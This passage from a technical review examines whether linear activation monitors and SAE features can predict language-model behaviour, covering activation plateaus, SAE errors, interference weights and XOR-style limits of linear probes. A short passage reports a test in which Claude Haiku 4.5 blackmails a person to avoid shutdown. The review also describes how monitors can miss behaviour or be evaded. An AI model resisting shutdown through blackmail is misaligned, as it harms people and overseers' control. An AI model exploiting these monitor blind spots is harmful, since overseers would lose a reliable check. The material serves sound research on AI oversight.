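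Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used the same approach on these three models and on Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B. For each direction, they computed the median response over 30 starting activations taken from five-token pieces of web text. Several of these models use SwiGLU and RMSNorm, so plateaus aren't specific to GPT-2's GELU and LayerNorm.

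The flat region also appears in the text a model generates. *Finding features in Transformers* rotated English activations in Qwen3 towards Mandarin, and the output began to change at about the same angle as the internal response. At about 20 degrees, roughly 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

These newer studies start from one activation and move away from it, not necessarily to a second real activation, and they don't freeze any blocks. There is now fairly good evidence that plateaus exist in current architectures, but the evidence that MLP blocks cause them still comes from GPT-2 Large.

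### Plateaus as error correction

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect plateaus. The paper studies features that are either absent (0) or present (1), with only a few present at once. A layer represents such features with interference ε if a suitable inner product recovers each one to within ε. When a network computes new features from old ones in superposition, errors in the old readings carry over into the new ones and can grow exponentially over many layers.

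To remedy this, they put an error-correction layer after each layer that computes something. They prove that one MLP layer can take about d^1.5 features stored in d dimensions (ignoring logarithmic factors) and return the same features with less interference, provided the initial interference is roughly 1/√d or less. With these layers, a network of fixed width can carry out very deep computations on more features than it has dimensions.

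The function c from the earlier table can serve as a simple error corrector if t is now the reading of one feature. If the feature is absent but five active features each overlap with it by 0.04, the reading is 0.2 and c returns 0. If the feature is present and interference lowers its reading to 0.85, c returns 1. With eight active features that each overlap by 0.05, the reading for an absent feature is 0.4, and three applications of c bring it down to 0. But with twelve such features, the reading is 0.6, and three applications raise it to 1, so the network treats the absent feature as present.

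*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also argues that thresholds in general suppress interference only while its total stays bounded. An attacker can look for an input whose many small overlaps all push one reading in the same direction.

A single threshold can flatten the response around only one of a feature's two states. In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a ReLU with a learned bias can set the small readings of absent features to zero, but it passes on any interference in the reading of a present feature. The function c needs its second neuron to flatten the response at high readings. So if plateaus surround both states of a feature, some part of the network must have a response that levels off at high readings as well as staying flat at low ones.

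In the same example, a random push should have little effect. In 4,096 dimensions, a random step of length 1 typically changes the reading along any given unit direction by 1/64, or about 0.016, far below the 0.25 at which c starts to respond. A step of the same length along the feature's own direction changes the reading by 1. The hypothesis therefore predicts a longer plateau in random directions than along feature directions.

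Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 only weak evidence for error correction. Their theory assumes features that are either on or off, and they acknowledge that real ones may vary in strength. If later layers depend on whether a text is slightly or extremely sarcastic, a layer that rounds every feature value to 0 or 1 would destroy useful information.

### Other explanations

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the theory paper, argued in a comment on the GPT-2 post that plateaus would appear even without superposition. Suppose a model answers the same exam question after several different sets of worked examples. The activations differ slightly each time but the right answer stays the same, so a model that performs well must give nearly the same output for all the activations in that region. Training does not encourage this stability around random vectors that no text produces. If the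 model also reads information along particular directions, perturbations along those directions will have larger effects than perturbations in random directions.

Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't establish superposition, but replied that Chan's account explains why a model should be insensitive, not how it becomes so. One possibility was that the final conversion to probabilities hides the changes. Heimersheim had tested this by perturbing the twelfth and last layer of GPT-2 small instead of the second, and the difference between real and random starting points disappeared. The intermediate layers must therefore absorb the perturbation somehow, whether or not this serves to remove interference.

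A commenter on LASR Labs' post about the work of Janiak and colleagues suggested that MLP blocks make the activations for different descriptions of the same thing more similar. For example, "General relativity was first laid out by" and a prompt about a German physicist with wacky hair should both lead to Albert Einstein, so the network benefits if their activations converge. If so, the differences between the activations are real information about the wording, which later layers no longer need. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer another possible explanation, in which real activations lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space and the network maps small departures from the surface back onto it.

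These explanations overlap, and more than one may be true. A useful test would be to train networks with no more features than dimensions, since equally sharp plateaus in those networks would show that superposition isn't necessary. Nonaka proposes related experiments on image classifiers and plain fully connected networks. Which explanation is right matters less for monitoring than for the theory of superposition, because all of them involve a response that is flat in some places and steep in others.

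### Why tiny nudges still produce proportional responses

Jaca and colleagues found that the effect of a very small nudge grows almost exactly in proportion to its size. This need not conflict with plateaus, mainly because the distances involved are so different. Their nudges had sizes of about 0.0004, while two activations of GPT-2 small at the layer that Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed are typically about 50 apart. That is more than 100,000 times as far, although the comparison is rough because the models differ.

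A single smooth curve can show both behaviours. Take

f(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with s = 20(t − 0.5).

The slope of f is 0.0067 at t = 0.1 and 5 at t = 0.5. Starting from t = 0.1, a step of 0.002 changes f by 2.02 times as much as a step of 0.001, so the response to small steps is almost proportional. But a step of 0.8 changes f by 0.999, while extrapolating from the slope at t = 0.1 gives a change of only 0.005. A proportional response means that the slope is nearly constant over the step, which can also be true on a plateau.

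The effect of a perturbation also depends on its direction and starting point. Interpolating toward another real activation is likely to cross a boundary, whereas a short step in an arbitrary direction is not. The starting point matters because real activations tend to lie on plateaus, as the comparison with random vectors in GPT-2 showed.

A plateau should suppress perturbations, which is compatible with the fast growth that Jaca and colleagues saw in the early layers. They measured absolute length, whereas the interpolation curves show distance relative to the gap between two outputs. If a perturbation starts at 1% of the distance between a and b and grows tenfold while that distance grows fiftyfold, it ends at 0.2% of the distance. The relative curve then looks flatter even though the perturbation has grown.

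Along the straight path from a to b, the score of a linear monitor changes by the same amount at every step, while most of the change in the model's output happens within a few steps. How much this matters depends on how often real text produces activations near a boundary. None of these experiments measured that, and the mixtures they tested there are artificial. If such activations are rare, the monitor's threshold only has to fall somewhere in the gap between two plateaus, and it doesn't need to match the exact position of the jump. If they are common, two inputs with almost the same score could lead to very different outputs.

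## Whether feature directions are the directions a model responds to

A linear monitor reads one direction, but later layers may not respond to that direction, or may respond mainly to others. Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out which directions models respond to. SAEs supply thousands of candidate directions at a time.

### The sensitive-direction test

To test a unit direction d, experimenters add a step of length α to an activation x, run the rest of the model from x + αd, and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. They compare four kinds of direction: a column of an SAE's dictionary, the SAE's reconstruction error (the direction from x to its reconstruction x̂), the difference between two real activations, and a random direction. The steps must be equally long because, for small steps, the KL divergence grows with the square of the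 length.

The test measures how the model responds to a feature. It does not measure how accurately a monitor reads the feature, because a monitor based on a latent uses the encoder row, not the dictionary column.

### The puzzle of SAE errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, then with random vectors at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so errors accumulating across the text could not explain it. The result was worrying because SAE training minimises the length of the error, on the assumption that a short error has little effect on the model's output.

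A month later, Jack Lindsey reported a related experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Lindsey set active latents in a four-layer model to zero or doubled them, then compared the resulting rise in loss with the rise caused by other perturbations of the same length. The preliminary results suggested that SAE directions have an unusually strong influence on the output. But Lindsey warned that random directions are a weak control, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

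Suppose the later layers of GPT-2 small respond equally to 50 of its 768 dimensions and not at all to the rest. On average, a random direction has 6.5% of its squared length in those 50 dimensions, so a small step that stays within them would cause about 15 times as much KL divergence as a random step of the same length. Feature directions and SAE errors both probably lie mostly in dimensions that the model uses, so a step along either could change the output more than a random step does, without the direction being special in any other way.

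Heimersheim and Mendel tried to correct for this by drawing random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They reported that moving an activation x towards another real activation changed the predictions sooner than moving it towards one of these random vectors. However, the direction from x to a target t is t − x, so every such move also subtracts part of x.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this by using the difference between two activations unrelated to x. If activations are weighted sums of feature directions plus a constant, the constant cancels in the difference, leaving a mixture of feature directions. Steps in these directions changed the predictions less than steps in directions computed by subtracting x. Differences between real activations also had almost the same effect as differences between random vectors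 with matching covariance. Heimersheim has since added a note to the earlier post saying that the choice of baseline may explain much of its result.

The new baseline removed most of Gurnee's anomaly as well. In layer 6, the SAE errors caused about as much KL divergence as the mixtures did. The result varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

Every SAE they tested had feature directions with more effect than purely random ones, but only some SAEs had feature directions with more effect than the mixtures. SAEs with fewer active latents per token had more influential directions. Surprisingly, the least influential came from an end-to-end SAE, which is trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that its directions are spread more evenly over the space, which would make them more like random ones.

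The errors of end-to-end SAEs barely changed the predictions up to a length of about 50, but their effect grew rapidly beyond that. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are typically 82 apart. These SAEs can apparently make large errors in directions that have little effect on the predictions. All these results are averages over about 2 million tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim found the pattern less clear in individual cases.

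### Activations built from SAE latents

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether a real activation is just a "bag" of latents, in which any plausible combination would do. They took the latents active in a real activation and replaced each with another that is active about equally often, keeping the original strengths. In a more careful version, they also matched the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and the others. They then moved real activations in layer 1 towards these synthetic ones and recorded where the final layer's activation changed fastest:

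| Target | Average length of the move at the fastest change |
|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, with matched similarities | 21.7 |
| Synthetic, with matched frequencies only | 24.8 |
| Random, with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 |

The synthetic targets matched for both frequency and the angles between latents gave results close to those for real activations, so the angles seem to matter. But the targets matched only for frequency were also further away, which delayed the change. When Giglemiani and colleagues scaled the steps to the distance, the gap between the two synthetic versions narrowed. Their directions also include the −x component that Lee and Heimersheim criticised, although all four kinds of target share it.

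A second experiment perturbed the synthetic activations in random directions. Even the carefully constructed ones had weaker plateaus around them than real activations do, and SAE reconstruction error explained little of the difference. The model's response to a latent may therefore depend on which other latents are active with it, and a monitor that reads only that latent doesn't measure the others.

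### Feature directions against their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the question in 2026 with a stricter comparison. Instead of asking whether the model is more sensitive to features than to random directions, they asked whether it is more sensitive to two features separately than to a mixture of them. They rotated an activation towards each direction, and towards mixtures of the two, until the response in a late layer reached a set threshold. They then fitted the curve

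(a/a₁)ᵖ + (b/b₁)ᵖ = 1,

where a and b are the components of the perturbation along the two directions, and a₁ and b₁ are the lengths needed along each direction alone. At p = 2, the model treats mixtures like pure directions. Above 2, a mixture needs a larger push. If we measure each component in units of a₁ or b₁, an even mixture needs 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the length of a pure direction:

| Directions in Gemma 2 9B | Average p | Extra length for an even mixture |
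|---|---|---|
| Concepts, from contrasting sentences | 2.42 | 6% |
| SAE dictionary columns | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions found by maximising the later response | 2.21 | 3% |
| Averaged differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 1% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | under 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | under 1% |

The concept directions come from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and they gave similar results in five other models. The averaged differences are a good control because they share the statistics of real activations and lack only the common concept. These results are the best evidence so far that models respond differently to feature directions than to other directions, but the difference is small. The fit also scales each direction by its own sensitivity, so a direction can have a high p even if the model barely responds to it.

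Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is larger than measured, because their candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, or 12–15% extra length. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the true ones. They also searched for directions with a high p, but in preliminary experiments the directions they found didn't behave like features.

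For steps small enough that the Jacobian J describes the response accurately, the squared response to a step v is vᵀJᵀJv. In d dimensions, this quadratic form has at most d independent directions of sensitivity, so a model can't respond more strongly to each of many more than d feature directions than to their mixtures. If models do respond more strongly to feature directions, the nonlinearity makes this possible.

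### What SAE errors contain

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the best linear map from x explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in an SAE's error x − x̂, depending on the SAE. They call the remainder nonlinear error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, widening the SAE while keeping the number of active latents fixed reduced the linearly predictable error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant.

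The model uses both parts. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

It would be easy to conclude that the model stores some information in a form no linear monitor can read, but this doesn't follow. Let Lx be the best linear prediction of the reconstruction x̂ from x, leaving out constants. The best linear prediction of the error x − x̂ is then x − Lx, and the remainder is

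(x − x̂) − (x − Lx) = Lx − x̂.

The nonlinear error is thus exactly the nonlinear part of the SAE's output, with the sign reversed, so it depends on the SAE as much as on the model. A linear monitor trained directly on x takes all of x as input, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the error is a bigger problem for an operator who looks only at the latents.

Part of an SAE's reconstruction error comes from features that the SAE could have learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors on such text, and a larger share of their remaining error was nonlinear. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues point out in *Features that Make a Difference* that ordinary SAEs learn from activations alone, so they tend to neglect features that have small activations but strongly influence the output. An operator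 who chooses which features to monitor from an ordinary SAE could miss these.

*ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions gave better predictions than the original activations. It splits the SAE's error into a part along the gradient of the prediction and a part perpendicular to it. Adding back the perpendicular part raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.33. A perpendicular change has no effect to first order, so this increase must come from the curvature of the model's response.

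### Latents that detect and latents that act

Researchers usually label a latent by the texts that activate it, so the label describes what the latent detects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored latents separately for how well they capture patterns in the input and how understandable their effects on the output are. Few latents scored highly on both. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

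A clear label for a latent is weak evidence that the model uses it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights often get interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect patterns in the text.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features of a Claude model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). Both responded to the word "green" when the prompt asked for the color of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature concerned the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colors. When the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

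The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the influential feature in ten groups of look-alikes. They scored its rankings from 0 (the influential feature always ranked first) to 1 (always last), so guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts that activate each feature, the model scored 0.457. Adding the output tokens that each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

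They found the same problem with features for desperation, in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Strengthening one of these features made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others did not. A monitor on any of these features might detect desperation in a text, but only one feature was shown to influence the blackmail.

The effects of even an influential latent can be hard to summarise with one number. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that a latent usually pushes the output in several directions rather than one consistent direction. The effects of different latents also don't simply add up. In a steering experiment in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), summing individual effects left a residual of 0.64, and including interactions between pairs reduced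 it to 0.39.

The size of the change also matters. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, notes that interesting steering results typically required feature values outside the range seen in ordinary text. A direction may therefore affect the model much more in these experiments than in normal use.

### Inner products between features

A model's own components also read features through inner products. If one feature writes to the residual stream along a vector o and a later one reads along a vector r, the strength of their direct connection is r·o. Researchers call this a virtual weight because it is a product of the model's weights, not a weight itself. In superposition, r and o overlap slightly even when the connection serves no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the useless or harmful connections interference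 weights.

In one of their toy networks, which stored 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead trained a method to rank the weights of such a network by importance, and removing the lowest-ranked ones left a network with a lower loss than the original. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between features can also help, by strengthening the correct reading when the features tend to occur together.

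Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer model with 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text and code. They replaced its MLP neurons with the features of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLP block's output from its input. They then multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave 331 million virtual weights.

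They measured each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness estimates the KL divergence that removing it would cause. For a weight w that feeds the score of one output token, this is

½ w² × the average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source and p is the model's probability for that token. Its helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, which is negative for a harmful weight.

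The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions". It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". By the formula, a weight that adds 2 to a token's score has an effectiveness of 0.32 if p is 0.2, but only 0.0002 if p is 0.0001.

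The correct answer, "E", gets the highest total score, although none of the three contributions to that total ranks it first. The direct path from the current token and its position scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the MLP block scores "ATION" highest. "E" has the highest total because all three also give it a fairly high score.

The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" to the output tokens ranges over ten orders of magnitude. Their median size is about a third of the largest, but their median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the maximum. Since effectiveness depends on w², the threefold difference in size accounts for only a factor of nine. Most of the rest must come from p, the probability of the target token when "IN" appears.

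Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of all virtual weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a total loss of 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Pruning by size did far worse. Large weights aren't always misleading, though. For example, those of a feature for Chinese text pointed to sensible continuations. Pruning also doesn't leave a simple model, since the remaining 30% is still about 99 million weights, 34 times the number of parameters in the original.

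One small model can show that a large inner product may have almost no effect, but how often this happens could be very different in a large model. This model has no normalisation and only one layer, so its features affect the output scores without passing through later MLP blocks. Its loss was also still falling when training stopped. Claude 3.5 Haiku may show the same pattern. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found that many of its virtual weights connect features that were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected interference but did not test how those weights affect the loss.

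The result also concerns virtual weights, which are inner products of two fixed directions, whereas a monitor takes the inner product of a direction and the activation from a particular text. Turner and colleagues' findings are therefore a reason not to judge a feature's influence by its cosine similarity with an output direction, but they don't show that a monitor trained and tested on real activations will fail.

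## The argument that an inner product cannot predict behaviour

A more general argument against linear monitors starts from the nonlinearity of MLP blocks and doesn't depend on any particular model. Let F(x) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the model's score for a token that begins a refusal. The argument has four premises:

1. A linear monitor reports w·x at one layer, with the same w for every input.
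2. The behaviour F depends on x through the MLP blocks after that layer.
3. Because those blocks are nonlinear, the direction in which F rises fastest changes with x.
4. At some inputs, F has a large gain in directions perpendicular to w.

Whichever w the operator picks, two inputs can have the same score and very different values of F, so the score does not bound the behaviour over all inputs.

### Why the conclusion follows

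Let g(x) be the gradient of F, the vector that points in the direction of fastest rise. A small step δ changes the score by w·δ and F by about g(x)·δ. If g(x) isn't parallel to w, some step perpendicular to w still has a component along g(x), so it changes F without changing the score. For the largest such change per unit of length, let θ be the angle between w and g(x):

unread gain = ‖g(x)‖ sin θ.

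Even when w is well aligned with the gradient g(x), at a cosine similarity of 0.9, a small input change that leaves the score unchanged can change F by up to 44% as much as the most effective change of the same size. The score determines F exactly only if g(x) is parallel to w at every input, which is possible in a linear network but not in one whose gradient changes direction.

For larger steps, suppose w has length 1, δ has length ε, and F has Lipschitz constant L in the region. Then

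|w·δ| ≤ ε and |F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Lε.

The change in the score and the change in F don't determine each other. An input change of size ε can move F by as much as Lε without changing the score, or move the score by ε without changing F.

The second inequality guarantees safety near a tested input. If F is 2 below a dangerous level at that input and L is 20, then every input within a distance of 0.1 is safe. But this guarantee doesn't involve the monitor, and an operator can't use the score to check whether a new input is within that distance, because inputs arbitrarily far apart can have the same score. The safe distance would also be only about 10⁻⁷ if L were about 17 million, the bound found earlier by multiplying the constants of 24 blocks.

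An alarm only has to separate inputs where F is above some limit from those where it is below, which requires less than bounding F. For example, take F = x₁(1 + x₂²) with a limit of zero. The gradient changes direction from input to input, but F is positive exactly when x₁ is, so a monitor on x₁ makes no errors. More generally, a linear alarm can separate the inputs perfectly whenever the surface where F equals the limit is flat, however much F curves elsewhere.

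If that surface isn't flat, the operator can still try to flag every dangerous input and accept some false alarms. The number of false alarms depends on where the harmless inputs lie. A linear monitor that flags two dangerous inputs also flags every point on the straight line between them, including any harmless inputs there.

### AND, XOR and the steep step

Suppose a model stores two on/off features in perpendicular directions. Feature a is 1 if the user asks for code that exploits a security flaw, and b is 1 if the user claims permission to test the system. The model writes the code only if both are 1. Hänni and colleagues point out that one neuron can compute this, because ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a AND b.

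| a | b | a + b | a AND b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A monitor on a gives a score of 1 whether or not the user claims permission, although the model writes the code in only one of the two cases. This is a problem for an operator who monitors only one feature direction, but not for linear monitors in general, since a monitor on a + b with a threshold of 1.5 predicts the behaviour perfectly.

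That monitor works because each feature is either 0 or 1. If a feature that is present can have any strength from 1 to 10, the inputs (1, 1) and (10, 10) contain both features, while (10, 0) and (0, 10) contain only one. The midpoint of the second pair is (5, 5), which lies on the line between the first pair, so no threshold on a weighted sum of the two strengths separates the first pair from the second.

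XOR defeats every linear monitor on a and b even when the features are strictly on or off. Consider a model that answers true/false questions and sometimes receives an instruction to lie. Let a be 1 if the statement is true and b be 1 if the instruction is to lie. The model answers "True" when exactly one of them is 1. Two neurons can compute this:

a XOR b = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1).

For any linear score s(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b + c,

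s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1).

A correct monitor would need both scores on the left to be above the threshold and both on the right to be at or below it, which is impossible. A threshold can classify at most three of the four inputs correctly. If all four are equally common, the best accuracy is 75%, yet the AUROC of every linear score is exactly 0.5.

The steep step from two neurons is a different case. In the earlier example, a shift of length 0.05 along the step's input direction u, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, takes the output from 0 to 1. The same shift typically changes the score on a random unit direction w by 0.05/64, or about 0.0008. If the coordinates have a typical size of 1, this score differs by about 1 between ordinary inputs, so the operator would not notice the shift.

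A monitor on u itself would still predict the output well, but two steps are enough to make monitoring fail along any single direction. Suppose the behaviour occurs if either of two perpendicular readings passes a step between 0.5 and 0.55. The pairs (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) both trigger it, while (0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) do not. The midpoint of the two triggering pairs is (0.3, 0.3), which lies between the two non-triggering pairs, so no linear monitor can separate the triggering pairs from the others. Only the first reading matters near the first step, and only the second matters near the second step. The argument relies on this change of direction.

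### Reading the activation after the MLP block

A monitor can avoid the XOR problem by reading a later activation. Once the two neurons have computed their values h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), XOR is simply h₁ − 2h₂, an inner product with (1, −2). A monitor on the residual stream can use a similar formula if the block has added a AND b to the stream and a and b are still there:

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

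If each of the three readings is off by at most ε, the result is off by at most 4ε, so a threshold of 0.5 works for any ε below 1/8.

The block may not even need to learn AND. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough ReLU layer with random weights almost always makes the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, as long as few features are active at once. Four neurons with weights of 1 and −1 show the idea:

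| Neuron | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | Weight in the readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b) | 1 | 1 | 2 | ½ |
| ReLU(a − b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| ReLU(b − a) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −½ |
| ReLU(−a − b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |

The weighted sum of neuron activations gives a neuron a positive weight if its input weights for the two features have the same sign, and a negative weight otherwise. The sum is 0 when only one feature is present and 1 when both are. In a wide random layer, the same rule works approximately for every pair of features at once.

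This theorem applies to the activations of the MLP's neurons. A transformer's MLP block then compresses these into a residual stream with about a quarter as many dimensions, which may not preserve every AND. Hänni and colleagues also show that the features must be readable with small error before the MLP layer. If a hyperplane separates a feature's presence from its absence by only a tiny margin, there may be no MLP layer after which the AND is linearly separable.

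Even when XOR is linearly readable, training may not find the right direction. If b is 0 throughout the training data, a and a XOR b have identical labels, so both fit the data equally well. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which both were linearly readable, but the readout for XOR needed weights about 2.4 times as large. Training usually penalises large weights, so a probe would tend to learn a. This helps if the operator wants to detect a, but a monitor for a behaviour that follows XOR would fail as soon as b changed. To prevent this in the lying example, the training data would have to include both honest and dishonest instructions.

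The operator could also keep the early activation and use a small MLP as the monitor, which could compute XOR from a and b itself. *Linear vs Non-linear Probes for Interpretability* warns that the more a probe can compute, the less we can infer from its success about what the model represents. This matters for understanding a model, but not for an operator who only wants a prediction.

Reading at a later layer only partly solves the problem, because other nonlinear blocks usually follow. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* notes that the token scores are linear in the final normalised vector, so a monitor that reads this vector can compute exactly the difference between the scores of "True" and "False" for the next token. But most behaviour that operators worry about takes many tokens, and the model runs each new token through all its MLP blocks again. A plan that the model carries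 out 500 tokens later therefore still depends on nonlinear computation that happens after the monitor's reading, even at the last layer.

### Steady behaviour on plateaus

The bound Lε allows a large output change at any input, but the outputs of trained models often change much less. On an activation plateau, even a sizeable change that the monitor doesn't measure leaves the output almost the same. Two inputs with similar scores on the same plateau are therefore more likely to lead to the same behaviour than the bound implies. This makes the fourth premise less important for typical inputs, although someone who searches for plateau boundaries could still find inputs with high gain.

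Plateaus don't solve the XOR problem. Suppose the model rounds its readings of a and b to 0 or 1 and then computes XOR. The output is constant around each of the four inputs, so the gain there is zero in every direction. But no linear score of a and b can separate the inputs that give 1 from those that give 0. A linear alarm works only if a flat surface separates the dangerous inputs from the safe ones, and a constant output near each input doesn't guarantee that.

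### Are trained networks close to linear?

If the later blocks of a real model were almost linear, the gradient would hardly change between inputs, and one direction would work for nearly all of them. The best-known case for near-linearity is Millidge's *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* (2023), which Millidge calls "pretty speculative". It notes, among other evidence, that linear probes work fairly well, that low-rank changes to a model's weights can edit its stored facts, and that averaging the weights of models fine-tuned from the same starting point gives a working model.

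In the comments, Millidge explained that the claim is about features, and that the map from input to output is clearly nonlinear. In a simplified version, a nonlinear function encodes the input as a vector z, in which features add up linearly, and a second nonlinear function decodes z into the output. Millidge guessed that feature representations are about 90% linear but called the number completely uncalibrated. A commenter suggested expecting features to be stored linearly in superposition because this should be more robust. If a feature's effect depended nonlinearly on its strength, small overlaps with other features could change the effect unpredictably.

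If this picture is right, a linear monitor can read the features in z accurately. This does not affect the argument about prediction, because behaviour still depends on the nonlinear decoder. Millidge also suggests that researchers may find linear features because those are the only kind they can recognise, and that training a model against interpretability tools could push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations.

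In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted the best linear map (plus a constant) from each MLP block's input to its output in three small models with 12 blocks each. R², the share of the output's variance that the linear map explains on new text, ranged from about 0.2 to above 0.99. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same size and both use GELU, but different blocks were close to linear in each, so the architecture doesn't determine which blocks are close to linear. The pattern across blocks was similar for encyclopedia articles, *Moby-Dick* and maths puzzles.

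Whipp then put the linear map into the model in place of the block and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better):

| Block, counting from 0 | R² of the linear map | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama-160m, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
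| llama-160m, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

Replacing the first block of llama-160m with a map that explained 96% of the variance nearly tripled the model's perplexity, from about 41. Whipp attributes this to the model's sensitivity to small early errors. R² can also be high because of a few very large output coordinates. For GPT-2's block 2, it was 0.996 overall but only 0.16 for the median coordinate. A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a map will reproduce behaviour that depends on the smaller coordinates.

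A poor linear fit also does not always mean a large rise in perplexity. In two blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the linear map explained only 4–7% of the variance, yet replacing either block raised perplexity by at most 5.1 from a base of 19.8. Whipp treats the results from this larger model as only a rough indication.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) gives the more favourable evidence for near-linearity. Replacing any one of GPT-2 Large's 36 MLP blocks with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the smallest increase was 1.9%, but replacing the first block raised perplexity by 513%. After some fine-tuning, five of GPT-2 Medium's 24 blocks could be replaced together without raising perplexity, though the fine-tuning may have let the other blocks partly compensate.

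According to Balogh, the nonlinearity makes almost no difference for most tokens and a large difference for a small minority. An average over all tokens can obscure these large differences. If the linear map raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in a thousand and changes nothing else, perplexity rises by only 0.5%. An operator who wants to catch rare behaviour may care mostly about these tokens.

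These tokens are hard to identify in advance. Balogh listed 221 tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in one sample of Wikipedia. Of the 149 that also appeared often enough in another sample, only 47 still needed it, so the need depends on context. Logistic regression on the activations predicted the need with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.61, and larger nonlinear classifiers weren't consistently better. But Balogh usually split the tokens at the median of how much they needed the nonlinearity, so each group contains many tokens that barely needed it. The low AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well a classifier could find the few tokens where the nonlinearity matters most.

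### Features the model does not use

A monitor could also fail because its direction represents something the later layers don't use. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that methods that study activations in isolation tend to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". This objection applies even to linear networks, whose later layers may not use every direction along which the activations vary.

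One reason is that activations inherit patterns from the data, whether or not the model uses them. Suppose every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as unrelated. A researcher could find the curve in the activations and mistake it for something the model uses. In another example, the activations represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and the later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE tends to learn one latent for each of the four objects, because then only one latent has to be active at a time. An operator who monitors the "red square" latent to predict the model's reaction to red objects would miss red circles.

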